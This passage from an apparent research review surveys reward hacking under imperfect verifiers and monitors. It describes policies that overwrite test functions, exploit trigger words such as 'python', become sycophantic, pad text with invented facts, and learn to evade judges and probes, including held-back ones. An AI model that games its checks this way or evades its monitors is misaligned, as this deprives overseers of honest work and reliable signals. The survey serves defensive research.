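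Suppose that one bad attempt in five has a feature that always gets it past the monitor, and that the monitor catches all the others. An evaluation would measure a detection rate of 80 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, *J* would be 0.75, the same as for the monitor with random errors. But bad attempts with this feature always receive a reward of 1, while good work receives 0.95 on average. The detection rate for these attempts is 0, so *J* for them is 0 − 0.05, or −0.05, and the reward slightly favours them over good work.

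Training will remove the bad attempts that the monitor catches. A growing share of the remaining bad attempts will have the feature, so the detection rate will fall from 80 per cent towards zero, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested different kinds of error in a controlled experiment. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check the answer, and built one kind of error at a time into the verifier. Both models began by solving roughly a fifth of the problems. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 85.6 per cent with a clean verifier, and supply the other two percentages below:

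| Error built into the verifier | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random, at a moderate rate | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Accuracy stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

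The last two errors differ only in the word that triggers them, but the "python" error did far more damage. With "Certainly", the models learned a polite opening and then mostly did the sum correctly, whereas with "python" they learned to write something that looked like a program, which they couldn't run, and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the attempts that contain a trigger *t*, a set they call *S<sub>t</sub>*, and average the advantages those attempts would have received from a perfect verifier:

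$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

If two of four attempts at a problem are correct, a perfect verifier gives those two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A phrase that appears only in the two wrong attempts has a conditional advantage of −1 on that problem. Rewarding the phrase also rewards whatever else the policy tends to do when it uses the phrase, which in this case is getting the answer wrong.

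The outcome also depends on how often the trigger appears before training. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually led to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because they appeared in answers that earned reward for being correct. Rare triggers with a negative one tended to disappear before they had much effect.

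*J* did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, so its initial *J* was higher, but training went worse, probably because its errors pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. In another test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Its *J* was close to zero at first, yet the models still learned the task after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and the other model, OLMo3-7B, found a way to confuse the language detector.

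A consistent false alarm can therefore do less harm than a consistent miss if the policy can avoid triggering the alarm and still do the task. The false alarm may still change the policy's behaviour in unwanted ways, as the switch to Chinese shows. Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a monitor flags every attempt in one area of work, the policy learns nothing about that area.

Occasional reliable checks help with some of these errors. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one at every tenth training step, most of the plateaus became only delays. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the perfect verifier every second step, and in most cases the trigger remained common in the answers. A developer who hopes to correct a weak monitor with a few human reviews would need to know which kind of error the monitor makes.

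### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do it. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward *r* with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - (1 - d)}{J}$$

For the monitor with 80 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, the reward for a pass becomes 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07, and the reward for a flag becomes −0.2/0.75, or about −0.27. Good attempts then earn exactly 1 on average, and bad ones 0. The drawback is that dividing by *J* magnifies the noise when *J* is small.

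The correction also has no effect if GRPO normalises the rewards afterwards, because that step cancels the subtraction and the division. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the normalised advantages.

Their "forward" correction gives each attempt that passes a weight of *f*, and each attempt that fails a weight of *f* − 1. Good attempts then get an average weight of

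$$(1 - f)f + f(f - 1) = 0$$

and bad ones get

$$(1 - d)f + d(f - 1) = -J$$

On average, training with this method discourages bad attempts and neither encourages nor discourages good ones. It requires only the false-alarm rate, which would be convenient for monitors because developers can measure that rate on ordinary harmless runs. Measuring a detection rate requires a good sample of bad behaviour.

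Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on mathematics problems with a real rule-based checker, which sometimes rejected correct answers. They estimated how often this happened by having a small model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Across four models, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher with the correction than with the checker's uncorrected rewards.

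The gain was larger in a test with artificial errors. The verifier passed 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected either 5 or 45 per cent of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. *J* was positive for both kinds of format, but again this did not guarantee learning, and training without a correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. Accuracy rose to 31.2 per cent with the backward correction and 31.9 per cent with the forward one.

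Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable error. There is little reason to expect either to work, because both use fixed error rates, and exploitation changes those rates during training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that the corrections need error rates as input, while analyzing systematic errors requires knowing the shape of those errors.

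That audit also describes an easy way to find some of them without asking a human to judge each case. The verifier is certainly wrong if it rejects a correct answer after someone rewrites it without changing its meaning, or if it accepts an answer after a change that makes it incorrect.

### When imperfect verifiers are good enough

The titles of two 2026 papers seem to contradict each other. In the first, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems while flipping the test results at random. In their main experiment, a flip reversed the verdicts on all eight attempts at a problem. At flip rates of up to 20 per cent, the average result stayed within 1 percentage point of training without flips, and at 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20 per cent, the true effect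 could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The policy could still learn because the average push kept its direction. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens 20 per cent of the time, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, of its normal strength, which is also the value of *J*. Flipping the verdicts on single attempts at a rate of only 10 per cent seemed to do more harm, lowering the score by about 3.6 points at the best stage of training, though only two runs in that comparison had the errors.

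In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) gave a verifier wrong answer keys for mathematics problems. The wrong answers came from the model they were about to train, so the keys contained mistakes the model already tended to make. Training with only wrong keys led to accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training with correct ones. When half of the keys were wrong, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO.

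Earlier studies reported that models learn surprisingly well from wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang checked the keys from one such study and found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

The two papers differ mainly in whether the errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, so the next pass could cancel an error from the last one, and they say they did not model persistent blind spots. A wrong key gives the same wrong verdict every time, and in Zhu and Kang's experiment it rewarded an answer the policy was already likely to give.

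An average value of *J* can hide this. Suppose a fifth of the questions have a wrong answer key that matches 40 per cent of the policy's wrong attempts. On those questions the verifier rejects every correct answer, so *J* is 0 − 0.4, or −0.4. If the verifier is perfect on the other questions, the average *J* is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.4), or 0.72. The average suggests a good training signal even though training on a fifth of the questions reinforces the policy's mistakes.

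But repeated errors don't always cause damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that occur naturally in a widely used set of Python problems. The original tests, about three per problem, let some incorrect programs through, and those programs pass every time. Zhang trained one group of models on rewards from these tests and another on rewards from about 105 tests per problem. He kept everything else the same and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

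In the main experiment, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the weaker tests raised the measured training reward by 8.37 points. But accuracy on new problems, measured with the larger set of tests, was only 0.20 points lower than after training on the stricter rewards, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss. An audit found that about 48 per cent of the programs that passed only the weaker tests were actually wrong, so most of the other apparent errors reflect problems with the tests more than with the programs.

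The share of rewards going to such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang takes this as a sign that training favoured some existing mistakes but did not teach the models to look for gaps in the tests. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps in the main experiment, so a stronger policy might still learn to look for those gaps.

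The effect was probably also small because each gap in the tests helped with only one problem. An incorrect program that passes the tests for sorting a list earns nothing on a question about dates, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every sum. Weak monitors may often have flaws that, like the "python" one, can be exploited on many tasks. When Ben-Levi and colleagues' monitors accepted an innocent explanation for a harmful act, they may have been generally bad at weighing such explanations, which a policy could learn to exploit.

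Zhang's study also suggests a check to run before training. He counted how many of the untrained model's 16 solutions to each problem passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The count predicted fairly well which problems would later produce undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could do something similar with a monitor by having people review a sample of the policy's unflagged attempts. This would find the monitor's errors that the policy already triggers, but not those it starts to trigger only during training.

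Such a check would need repeating as the policy improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a verifier without an answer key caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one. It rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent on the hardest quarter. The detection and false-alarm rates come from separate breakdowns of the data, so subtracting one from the other would not give a valid *J*. But at a detection rate of 17 per cent, any false-alarm rate above 17 per cent makes *J* negative, and a policy that kept learning from the verifier would get worse.

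## A monitor as a penalty or filter during reinforcement learning

In the verifier experiments, the verifier's verdict was the whole reward. A developer can also keep an existing reward, such as the result of running tests, and add a monitor that looks for cheating. When the monitor flags an attempt, the developer subtracts a penalty from the attempt's reward or leaves the attempt out of training.

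In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared ways of using a monitor during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks with a known loophole, and ran every setting with ten random seeds.

Some of the monitors were judges, language models that read an answer and score it for cheating. The judges had between 235 billion and about a trillion parameters, while the policy had 4 billion. This makes the setup a favourable case for oversight rather than a weak-to-strong experiment, so where these judges fail, a judge weaker than the policy would probably fail too.

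### Three tasks with a loophole

Most of the experiments used programming exercises. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed all the tests. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the policy wrote its own function with that name, it replaced the real one and could be made to pass any solution. An answer counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones. The model almost never tried this before training, but without a monitor it ended up hacking in all ten training runs.

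In the medical task, each patient's question came with a leading question that suggested a wrong diagnosis half the time. The policy received a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. It became more sycophantic, even though the reward for a correct answer was twice as large.

The biography task rewarded the number of facts in a paragraph, the share of them that were true, and the quality of the writing. The loophole was that the number of facts counted double. Without a monitor, the policy padded its paragraphs with invented details. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of true facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

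Besides the judges, Wong and colleagues used probes that read the policy's internal activations. The standard probe for the programming task was trained on examples of deception in unrelated tasks. For comparison, the researchers also simulated monitors with accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 per cent by randomly flipping some of the true labels.

### The accuracy at which hacking stops paying

When the monitor's verdict is the only reward and its errors are random, any positive *J* is enough for the policy to improve. A positive *J* may not be enough for a penalty, which also has to outweigh the reward from exploiting the loophole.

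Wong and colleagues set the standard penalty at 3.0, the same as the reward for passing the tests. A hack earns 0.5 if the monitor flags it and 3.5 if not. With the 90 per cent accurate simulated monitor, it earns an average of 0.8 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5).

Around when hacking usually begins, the policy solves about 35 per cent of problems honestly. The average reward for an honest attempt is then 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0, or 1.25, which is more than hacking earns. The paper says the false-alarm penalty applies to correct attempts, but its figure of about 1.25 only fits if a tenth of all honest attempts are penalised.

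More generally, let *s* be the share of problems that the policy solves honestly and *w* the size of the penalty as a multiple of 3.0. With detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the average rewards are

$$R_{\text{hack}} = 3.5 - 3wd, \qquad R_{\text{try}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3wf$$

Trying pays better when

$$wJ > 1 - s$$

With the standard penalty and *s* = 0.35, *J* must exceed 0.65. A simulated monitor with accuracy *a* has a *J* of 2*a* − 1, so the break-even accuracy is 82.5 per cent. The 90 per cent monitor is above this threshold (*J* = 0.80), and the 70 per cent monitor is well below it (*J* = 0.40).

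This calculation averages over problems, but GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. On a problem that the policy never solves, *s* is zero and even the 90 per cent monitor isn't good enough, because hacks earn 0.8 and honest attempts earn 0.2 after false alarms.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, describes a run that failed in roughly this way. The simulated monitor was 90 per cent accurate, but hacks still got a higher reward than the 0.5 given to most wrong answers, and training reinforced them. By the post's calculation, a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.10. A larger penalty also takes away more reward when the monitor wrongly flags honest work.

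### Random errors and real ones

Most runs that used a judge or a probe for the penalty still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge then solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

Wong and colleagues had measured the real monitors before training, on a fixed set of honest answers and hacks:

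| Monitor | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

Simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher measured accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the ability to solve problems. For example, the judge did not do much better than the 70 per cent monitor, although it should have if its errors had been random. A hack would then have earned only about 0.04 more than an honest attempt under the judge, compared with 0.75 more under the 70 per cent monitor.

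This probably happened because the judge's errors, unlike random flips, depended on what the answer looked like. The hacks it missed tended to share certain features, several of which became more common in runs that trained against it. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single flaw explains the result.

Real monitors don't always do worse than simulated ones, though. In *Steering RL Training*, a probe that was only 80 per cent accurate during training prevented hacking in all three runs, while the 90 per cent accurate simulated monitor failed in one of three. Three runs are too few to show that the probe was better. But the probe was trained on hacks of this programming task, and the researchers suggest that it may have detected behaviour that precedes a hack. If so, wrongly flagging an answer that is nearly a hack may do more good than harm.

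The later experiments give some support to probes of this kind. Wong and colleagues trained one on hacks from three unmonitored runs and used it for the penalty. When they repeated those runs with the probe, the model did not hack in any of them, and the probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds. However, the repeated runs used the same problems in the same order as the runs that supplied the probe's training data, an advantage few developers would have.

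### Penalties and dropped attempts

Dropping flagged attempts seems gentler than penalizing them. GRPO computes the group's average from the remaining attempts, and the dropped ones do not push the policy in either direction. Hacking still broke out in four of ten runs when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every hack, even though no hack could then be rewarded.

The problem lies in what counts as a hack. An answer that replaces the tests but also solves the problem is not one, so it stays in training and earns the full reward. Suppose the policy solves a certain problem in 2 out of 10 attempts, whether or not it also replaces the tests:

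- Of 10 attempts that leave the tests alone, 2 earn 3.5 and 8 earn 0.5.
- Of 10 attempts that replace the tests with trivial ones, 2 earn 3.5, and the filter drops the other 8 because they are hacks.

Among the attempts that remain, replacing the tests appears to work every time. The average reward is 1.5, so the 8 honest failures get negative advantages, while no attempt that replaces the tests does. The policy learns to replace the tests more often, and most of the attempts that do so are hacks. In the real runs, some attempts failed their own replacement tests and stayed in training with a low reward, which would weaken this effect.

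With perfect labels, a penalty of 3.0 lowers the reward for each of the 8 hacks to 0.5, the same as for each of the 8 honest failures, so replacing the tests no longer improves the average.

The earlier post reported only a slight rise in hacking, to 0.9 per cent, after using perfect labels to drop hacks. It used three runs of 200 steps, while the later paper used ten runs of 400, so the earlier experiment was probably too small and too short to show the problem.

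According to the post, a filter can also fail by dropping too many attempts. If it removes most of a batch, the few that remain determine the update, so any hack among them has a large effect. Across all the monitors in the post, hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four runs with dropping and one with a penalty. However, for monitors of equal accuracy, models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with a penalty, presumably because a false alarm removes good code from the update under dropping but discourages it under a penalty.

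ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a similar effect in a different kind of training. Perfectly labelled outcomes could still make a model more likely to hack, even when the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. A label that covers only the outcome leaves open how the model got there. In a follow-up analysis of the reasoning, half of the texts mentioned a test case and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests.

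Penalties might also help with harm outside the task. According to *Steering RL Training*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a penalty with perfect labels was effective against the spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment in a large model. Because the labels were perfect, this result can't show whether a monitor that misses some hacks would give the same protection.

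### Penalties that grow with suspicion

A fixed penalty is the same for a barely suspicious answer and a blatant hack if both score above the threshold. Wong and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to the monitor's score. This gives the policy more information, since it can learn that one honest answer looks slightly more suspicious than another.

That extra information can do harm. When a graded probe penalty had double weight, 40 per cent of runs degenerated, meaning that the policy almost stopped solving problems and produced trivial code or gibberish. If the monitor penalises nearly every attempt in a group, an answer that makes no attempt but avoids the penalty gets the best score, and training reinforces it. Degeneration was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs, and is easier for a developer to notice than most hacking.

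Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used the same rewards of 0.5 and 3 with two other small models. They measured how strongly each model's activations pointed in a direction associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward of attempts that scored above their group's average. They compared subtracting an amount from the reward with multiplying the reward by a factor:

| Model | Hacking without intervention | With subtraction | With multiplication |
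|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |

The size of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. With the settings used, a hack with a reward of 3.5 and a score one standard deviation above average still gets 1.5 after subtraction, more than the 0.5 that a failed honest attempt earns. Multiplication lowers its reward to about −1.6. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether multiplying is better than subtracting an equally large amount.

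### Penalty weight, threshold and task difficulty

The break-even condition explains why weak penalties failed in the programming task. At half the standard weight, *J* would have to exceed 1.3, which is impossible. Even with a perfect monitor, a hack would earn a reward of 2.0, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues found that weak penalties did not reduce hacking, and that the policy learned to hack without first having to evade the monitor.

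At double weight, a *J* of 0.33 should be enough, and both the judge and the probe were above that before training. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more often, but they also put more pressure on the policy to change whatever the monitor reacted to. The researchers measured this pressure by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. More pressure correlated with fewer hacking runs (−0.65) and, more weakly, with larger shifts in the activations that the probe read.

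Lowering the threshold for a flag is another way to strengthen the signal. The probe's rates on the fixed set of answers were:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Detection rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 40% | 88% | 0.48 |

For training, Wong and colleagues recommend a high detection rate, even if it brings many false alarms. This fits a theoretical result that Gupta and Joshi cite, that the accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier depends on how the verifier performs when it lets almost no bad work through. For a monitor, that means a threshold at which it misses almost nothing.

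Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. The untrained model solved 20 per cent of the standard problems, and every unmonitored run on them hacked. Wong and colleagues also used an easier set, of which the untrained model solved 49 per cent. On that set, 60 per cent of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set hardly changed the result, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

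The break-even condition also depends on how often the policy succeeds honestly. At the standard penalty, the required *J* is 0.80 if the policy solves 20 per cent of problems and 0.51 if it solves 49 per cent. Wu and Tang tested the effect of honest reward more directly by limiting how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. Both of their models started hacking sooner when the limit was lower. Easier problems prevented hacking entirely in Phi-4-mini, but not in Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them.

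This is a problem for weak supervision, which developers need most on hard tasks. A loophole increases reward most for a policy that rarely solves the task as intended, so that policy needs the most accurate monitor.

### The same lessons in medicine and biography

Wong and colleagues then combined several of these changes on the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probes as filters instead of penalties.

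In the medical task, the original probe had no effect. The improved setup lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and reduced performance by only 1.2 points. Yet the probe would have been close to useless as an alarm for human reviewers, because at its new threshold it flagged 75 per cent of sycophantic answers and 48 per cent of the others (*J* = 0.27). The judge did as well after similar changes, with no loss of performance.

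The biography results were more mixed. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It detected 68 per cent of hacks in the fixed set, but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged in training. The improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 points, which the paper counts as full suppression. But an answer counted as a hack only if fewer than 20 per cent of its facts were true and its detail score was above 0.7. The judge stopped this extreme padding, but only 32 per cent of facts were true, compared with 49 per cent in models trained without the loophole.

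The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that better designs reduced hacking from 70–100 per cent to zero. The later full paper claims only that some interventions reduced it to the level before training. It adds that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

### Accuracy before and during training

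A developer who has to choose a judge will usually test the candidates on stored answers. Wong and colleagues did this for four judges on the programming task:

| Judge | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 11.1% | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 4.7% | 0.82 |

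The paper describes these results as similar, but the detection rates differ by up to 20 points. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B are the easiest to compare because their detection rates are almost the same. The policy solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7 per cent after training with Qwen3 235B. The untrained model solved about 12 per cent, so the policy learned almost nothing useful in the runs with Qwen3 235B.

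Judges that scored higher on an independent capability index generally lost less accuracy during training. This suggests that capability matters in a way the fixed test did not measure, although four judges are too few to establish a trend. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training, so more computation per verdict is not a dependable fix.

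The same problem occurs when a model checks mathematical answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small verifier, fine-tuned for this task, that performed well on a fixed test. When it supplied the reward, the policy's true performance dropped steeply near the end of training and the run collapsed. This did not happen with a rule-based verifier or with a model verifier that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning for accuracy on stored answers may have made the verifier easier to exploit.

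A monitor can also get worse during a run in which the policy's answers show nothing wrong. In one run with a low threshold, Wong and colleagues' probe at first flagged about 60 per cent of answers, all of them false alarms. The policy never hacked, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But when they tested the probe on stored hacks, using the trained policy's activations, its detection rate had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent. Training had removed the false alarms by changing the policy's activations, and this change also made the probe miss more real hacks.

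Dropping flagged attempts prevented such shifts in the experiments with probes, though in some runs the agent still hacked by exploiting weaknesses the probe had from the start. With judges, dropping flagged attempts worked no better than penalizing them.

### Judges held back from training

A common-sense precaution is to train with one monitor and keep another for checking the finished model. The second monitor does not affect the reward, so training does not directly teach the policy to exploit that monitor's weaknesses.

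Wong and colleagues tested this on three of the runs that had used Qwen3 235B for the penalty. The accuracy of the judges changed as follows:

| Judge | Used in training | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | yes | −43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | no | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | no | −30% | −48% to −12% |

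The judges not used in training lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the one that was. The intervals are wide, but all exclude zero.

Some of this drop may be due to hacks becoming more common rather than to evasion, because the judges recognise honest answers more reliably than hacks. Their accuracy would then fall even if both error rates stayed the same. If every answer were a hack, accuracy would equal the detection rate. GLM 5.1's accuracy would fall from 85 to 67 per cent for this reason alone, but Kimi K2.5's would fall by only about 5 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by about 3, far less than the drops Wong and colleagues observed. The policy had therefore probably learned to write hacks that looked innocent to language models in general.

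The four judges all read the same text with the same instructions, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might not share the weakness. Still, using a different model from a different company was not enough to make the check independent.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a case in which a held-back monitor kept working. Qwen3-8B was trained against a simple monitor that scored programs by the words in them. At first it separated cheating from honest programs very well, with an area under the curve of 0.96. By step 240 this had fallen to 0.14, meaning that honest programs usually looked more suspicious than cheating ones. Cheating was back to 46 per cent of the programs that passed the visible tests. HACKTRACE, a different kind of detector that was not used in the run, still flagged 96 per cent of those cheating programs.

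A single pair of monitors can't show which differences between them matter. A monitor that uses different evidence seems likely to be more independent than another model that reads the same answer, but a developer would have to test this after training, using known hacks from the trained policy. Good results on hacks from the policy before training would not be enough, since the held-back judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment also did well on those.

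### Using flags without changing the reward

A penalty of any size can fail if the monitor misses some kinds of cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating. Their monitor caught every case of one kind and none of the other two. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in about 4.7 per cent of attempts, and the monitor could catch a little under half of these.

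With a penalty, the policy stopped cheating in the way the monitor could detect, but it learned to cheat in one of the other ways on about 26 per cent of attempts. The monitor's detection rate dropped to zero, so someone who relied on its flags would have concluded that the policy no longer cheated. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, because the penalty never applied to the remaining hacks.

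Dropping flagged attempts did not solve this either. In six simpler environments, a much smaller model trained with either method almost entirely stopped using detectable hacks but still used undetectable ones at a high rate.

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor's flags to decide where in the model learning happens. They add two groups of neurons to the model, one meant for the desired behaviour and one for cheating. An unflagged attempt updates both groups, and a flagged attempt updates only the one for cheating. A flag doesn't change the reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding one. After training, they remove the neurons meant for cheating.

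While both groups were active, the policy cheated in the detectable way on up to 38 per cent of attempts. After one group was removed, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Removing one group without having used the flags still left a cheating rate of about 22 per cent, so the flags contributed to the reduction.

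This result probably occurs partly because a policy that already gets its reward from detectable hacks has little incentive to discover undetectable ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the simpler environments the policy kept producing undetectable hacks during training and the method still reduced them. The method can also remove useful skills along with the neurons that the researchers delete, and in some settings the policy cheats so consistently that it has no honest work to learn from.

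The standard method also trains the remaining part of the model on separate tasks without loopholes, which a developer may not have. Skipping this step made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzles, but it reduced performance almost to zero in two of the simpler environments.

In these reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers used short programs as monitors, chose the programs' blind spots, and ran them in environments where they knew penalties would fail. They did not test a language model as the monitor. A language model's mistakes would be less consistent than those of a program that always catches one kind of cheating and never the others, and the method depends on the flagged hacks having enough in common with the ones the monitor misses.

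## A smaller model as the source of the reward

Wong and colleagues penalized the policy using judges far larger than it, and the policy still earned most of its reward from tests. In the setup closest to weak-to-strong training, the weaker model's score is the whole reward or is used to select among the strong model's attempts. Several experiments come close to this, though in some of them the judge is weak only compared with better judges.

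### Two judges for the same policy

Plesner and colleagues, who found that random flips did little harm, also tried using a language model as a judge instead of running the unit tests. The judge read each program along with its three tests and predicted which tests the program would pass, and these predictions supplied the reward. The policy was again Qwen3 8B. They tried two judges, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, so only the first was smaller than the policy.

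The researchers then ran the real tests on programs for 90 held-out problems. A score of 1 means that every program passed all its tests:

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The small judge was of some use, since the policy ended well above its starting point. But some of that gain may not reflect better coding, because the untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer. The policy peaked at step 39 and then got worse, while the judge's scores kept rising. Gupta and Joshi classify this run as a plateau, but the true score fell by about 0.05 after the peak.

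Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct work, but a larger share of what the 4B judge accepted was wrong. This could have caused the worse policy or resulted from it, because a policy that makes more mistakes gives its judge more chances to accept one. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and never tested the two on the same programs. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can matter a great deal, but it does not show which property of the judge made the difference.

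### Accuracy on stored answers

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of many judges on the same 2,000 answers, one correct and one incorrect for each of 1,000 reasoning questions. At least two people checked every label. The judges saw the reference answer, so they mostly had to compare each answer with it. Qwen3-4B got 92.0 per cent right and Qwen3-1.7B got 81.1 per cent. The far larger Llama-3.3-70B got 83.3 per cent, so a model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges.

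Gupta and Joshi report that when judges like these supplied the reward, those with an accuracy of 81 per cent or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with an accuracy of 92 per cent or more improved it. The result does not cover judges with accuracies in between.

This result also doesn't fit the theory of random errors, under which a judge with 81 per cent accuracy on a balanced test (*J* = 0.62) should slow learning but not reverse it. The weaker judges therefore probably made errors that the policy could exploit, or did worse on the policy's answers than on the stored ones.

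Judges can do much worse on harder answers. For a second test set, Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Qwen3-4B judged 72.4 per cent of them correctly and Qwen3-1.7B 51.5 per cent. Since 70.9 per cent of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would have nearly matched the larger model and easily beaten the smaller one. Ordinary answers are much easier to judge, but reinforcement learning may push a policy towards answers that judges get wrong.

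Accuracy is an even weaker guide to a judge's value as a source of reward when comparing a model with a fixed program. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, got only 67 per cent right on the main test, partly because it handles multiple-choice and free-text answers badly. Yet Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which xVerify, a trained judge, was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved on it by just 0.8 points as a source of reward. This is probably because answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, which a policy can learn not to use, while language models more often accept wrong answers.

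### Undeserved credit from a weak rubric judge

Many tasks have no single correct answer for a judge to check against. For these, developers may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and reward the policy for the share of the rubric its answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and scientific questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models checked the results but did not influence training.

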